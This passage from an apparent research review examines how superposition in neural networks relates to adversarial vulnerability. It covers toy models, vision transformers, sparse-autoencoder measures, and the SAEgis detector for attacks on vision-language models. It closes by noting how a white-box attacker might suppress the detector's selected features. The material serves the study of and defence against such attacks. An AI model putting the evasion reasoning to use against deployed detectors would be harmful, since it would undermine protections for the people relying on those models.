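A split by direction avoids this mistake. The 50 changes combine into a movement with a component of 0.5 along the target's direction, which a projection would find. But someone trying to explain the attack wants to know which features produced that movement, and the projection would not show this.

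The example also differs from the account based on non-robust features. Each of the 50 features could be a robust predictor of the correct label on its own, and the weakness comes from how the network stores them.

### Toy models that reconstruct their input

Researchers can test this idea most directly in toy models, where they know every feature in advance. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was present. Rare features seldom occur together, so more of them can overlap in the network. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, estimated from the squared weights.

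Researchers trained 30 models at different feature frequencies and attacked each with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition generally had larger reconstruction errors under attack, but the errors dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Opposite features interfere only negatively, and the ReLU on the output can remove negative interference.

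Intervening on how often features occur also changes the inputs on which the models are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should hide the effect rather than create it, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs are active and the attacker has fewer routes to the output.

They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in models trained on equally sparse data. In the one pair of models they examined closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Many robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well as their number.

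### Toy models that choose a class

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier to study wrong decisions rather than reconstruction errors. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the oracle is a formula that gives the class with the most evidence as the correct label. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

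One of their arrangements for three classes in two dimensions shows how such an attack works. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71), and suppose the network scores each class by the extent of h along its direction. An attacker raises only the evidence for class 3:

| | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Network's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
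| Benign | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, −0.14 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Attacked | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.06 | Class 1 | Class 2 |

The attacker changed the network's prediction without changing the evidence for either the original class or the newly predicted one. Direction v₃ points partly towards v₁ and partly away from v₂, so the network treats evidence for class 3 as evidence for class 1 and against class 2. The attacker's change is relevant to the model's decision but not to the oracle's.

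Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation of a given length for this kind of network. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the directions from which the network computes its scores for the original class s and the target class t. The perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·(Wδ) = δ·Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41). The class 3 component accounts for half of its squared length.

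PGD found perturbations close to the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is not very surprising, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between the scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. A linear classifier without superposition would also show close agreement.

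In the control experiment, where the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions and all 1,000 attacks failed. The attacker could change the answer only by giving another class the most evidence, which also changed the correct label. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. Adding classes also narrows the gap in evidence between the top two classes, so superposition may not account for the whole drop.

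Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the input features were correlated. When the features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred.

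### From toy models to image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the true features in an ordinary image network, so Stevinson and colleagues looked at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on four image collections and inserted a narrow layer with m outputs just before the class scores. They then used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from class s to class t would affect the scores of all the other classes.

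On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted effects and those of real attacks was 0.89 at m = 2 and 0.16 at m = 10. Much of this difference follows from the design, because at m = 2 the network computes all ten scores from two numbers, so changing two scores also changes most of the others in a fixed pattern. The correlation shows that attacks change other classes' scores through the overlaps, but it does not show that the overlaps make the network vulnerable.

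Their accuracy figures allow a more direct check. These are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Outputs of the narrow layer (m) | Average overlap between class directions | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack stays low even as benign accuracy rises, which suggests that the vulnerability isn't just due to having too few dimensions. But the table is also evidence against superposition in the last layer being the main cause, because a fivefold reduction in overlap raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. The attack made about 80% of the correct answers wrong at m = 2 and about 85% at m = 10. Overlaps in earlier layers may matter more, but this experiment did not change them directly.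 Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Sparse autoencoders

To study earlier layers, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which estimate a layer's features from its activations. An SAE turns the N activations h into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h from it:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D, with D larger than N

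Training adjusts the directions d_i to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping only a few entries of z active. One version penalizes the sum of the entries, and another keeps only the k largest. If the method works, each d_i corresponds to one feature, and an attack can be described by the difference between the lists for x′ and x.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. For the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, because activations are harder for an SAE to reconstruct when many features overlap. They know of no other explanation, but one possibility is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier for almost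 any method to compress.

Here Gorton and Lewis intervened on robustness and used reconstruction error only as a proxy for superposition. They could not change the superposition of a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so the causal evidence that superposition creates vulnerability comes from toy models.

They also counted active features in 100,000 benign and 100,000 attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks making many small changes that add up. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. PGD is the stronger attack, so it may produce more interference, but the extra features could also appear because the SAE describes activations poorly when they differ from those it was trained on.

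### Adversarial training can increase the number of features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a measure based on SAEs. Let p_i be feature i's share of all activation, added up over many inputs. The effective number of features is

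F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features in networks of different sizes trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the networks had two classes to distinguish, adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value. When they had ten, it tended to lower the number, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

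These results contradict the simple prediction, since networks became more robust while their measured superposition rose. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas one with little capacity has to discard some. This could explain Gorton and Lewis' ImageNet results if the task leaves ResNet18 little spare capacity. The two groups also measured different things. A higher effective number of features doesn't by itself mean more harmful interference, because the features might overlap in ways that attackers can't easily exploit.

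Bereska and colleagues did not vary superposition independently, and they leave open whether it is causally connected to robustness. Their measure depends on the quality and settings of the SAE, so they recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than as a literal count of features.

### Which features does robust training discard?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis. He scaled 30 of the 100 features to a maximum of 6.0 to represent robust features, and the other 70 to a maximum of 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. An ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels. According to Elimadi, adversarial training discards non-robust features, and superposition falls because the network has fewer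 features to store.

The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it likely. The maximum values differ by a factor of 30, so completely missing a large feature adds about 900 times as much squared error as missing a faint one. The attack is also much larger than the faint features. At the highest sparsity, an active faint feature has a value of about 0.19, while the permitted perturbation has an average length of roughly 0.9. A network that had to simplify at all would drop the faint features first. Non-robust features in photographs need not be faint in this way, and as Elimadi acknowledges, a model that reconstructs numbers is only a rough substitute for an image classifier.

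He also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features at those levels. In a separate test where all 100 features had the same scale, adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore doesn't require a special class of non-robust features.

### Detecting attacks with SAE features

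An SAE can also be part of a detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes one called SAEgis, which protects vision-language models (VLMs). These models take an image and text as input and answer in text. The experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which turns an image into a series of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. The SAE has 32,768 features, 64 of which are active for each token.

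To select features, SAEgis needs 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones. It gives each feature a score for each image:

score = highest activation on any token × log(1 + number of tokens on which the feature is active)

Because of the logarithm, a strong, local signal can score about as high as one spread over the whole image. For example, a feature with a highest activation of 2 scores 4.6 if active on nine tokens and 9.2 if active on 99. SAEgis subtracts each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked images and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences.

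For a new image, the detector computes the average number of these 256 features active per token. It raises an alarm if this average exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed. The detector therefore needs attacked images only to choose its features, and at deployment it doesn't need the benign original. The clean set has only 100 images, so the two or three highest averages in it largely determine the threshold.

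The experiments used three attacks designed to carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks detected. Each test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. The main comparison was with a simpler detector that measures how close the model's activations are to the averages for clean and attacked images.

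Both methods worked well when the features came from the same image collection and attack as the test, with the simpler detector doing slightly better on medical images. When the features came from natural images and the test used medical images, or the reverse, the simpler detector's precision fell from almost perfect to about 70% on average, while a version of SAEgis that combined three layers kept precision and recall above 90% in most cases. This comparison somewhat favours SAEgis, because the choice of layers and of 256 features relied on a test of transfer from natural to medical images.

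How well SAEgis worked on new attacks depended on which layer its features came from. The researchers chose features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Performance dropped sharply with features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model. SAEgis still worked well with features from the first block of the image encoder, which responds to textures and edges.

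### A sign of an attack need not be its cause

SAEgis selects features because they are more active on attacked images, but these features may not change the model's answer. An attack might add a fine texture that strongly activates an early feature that later layers don't use, while the model gives the wrong answer for other reasons. Such a feature would help detect the attack even though it didn't affect the decision. The first block's success across different attacks is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it.

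Conversely, a feature that causes the wrong answer may be common in clean images, which would make it a poor sign of an attack. For example, an attack that makes a model describe a dog as a cat may activate the same "cat" feature that photographs of cats activate.

The reconstruction results also suggest that attacked images are not wholly foreign to an SAE. The proposed explanation for SAEgis is that the SAE learns the patterns of clean images and attacks deviate from them. But the SAE reconstructed attacked images about as accurately as clean ones. In a preliminary test on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, Stevinson and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. They selected images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it:

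| Layer | Benign accuracy after reconstruction | Accuracy on attacked images after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

The SAE's features therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work. Rewriting the activations in terms of those features does not purify the input, but it gives researchers a list of features to intervene on. Setting the 256 features selected by SAEgis to zero in an attacked image would show whether the wrong answer depends on them. Adding the attack's changes in those features to the benign image would show whether they are enough to cause the wrong answer. Because of interference, researchers would have to test the features both individually and in groups.

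Whether a feature helps cause the wrong answer or is only a sign of an attack matters most against white-box attackers, who can easily drop changes that an attack doesn't need. The three attacks used to test SAEgis were not designed to evade it. If the selected features contributed little to the wrong answer, an attacker might be able to suppress them while barely weakening the attack.
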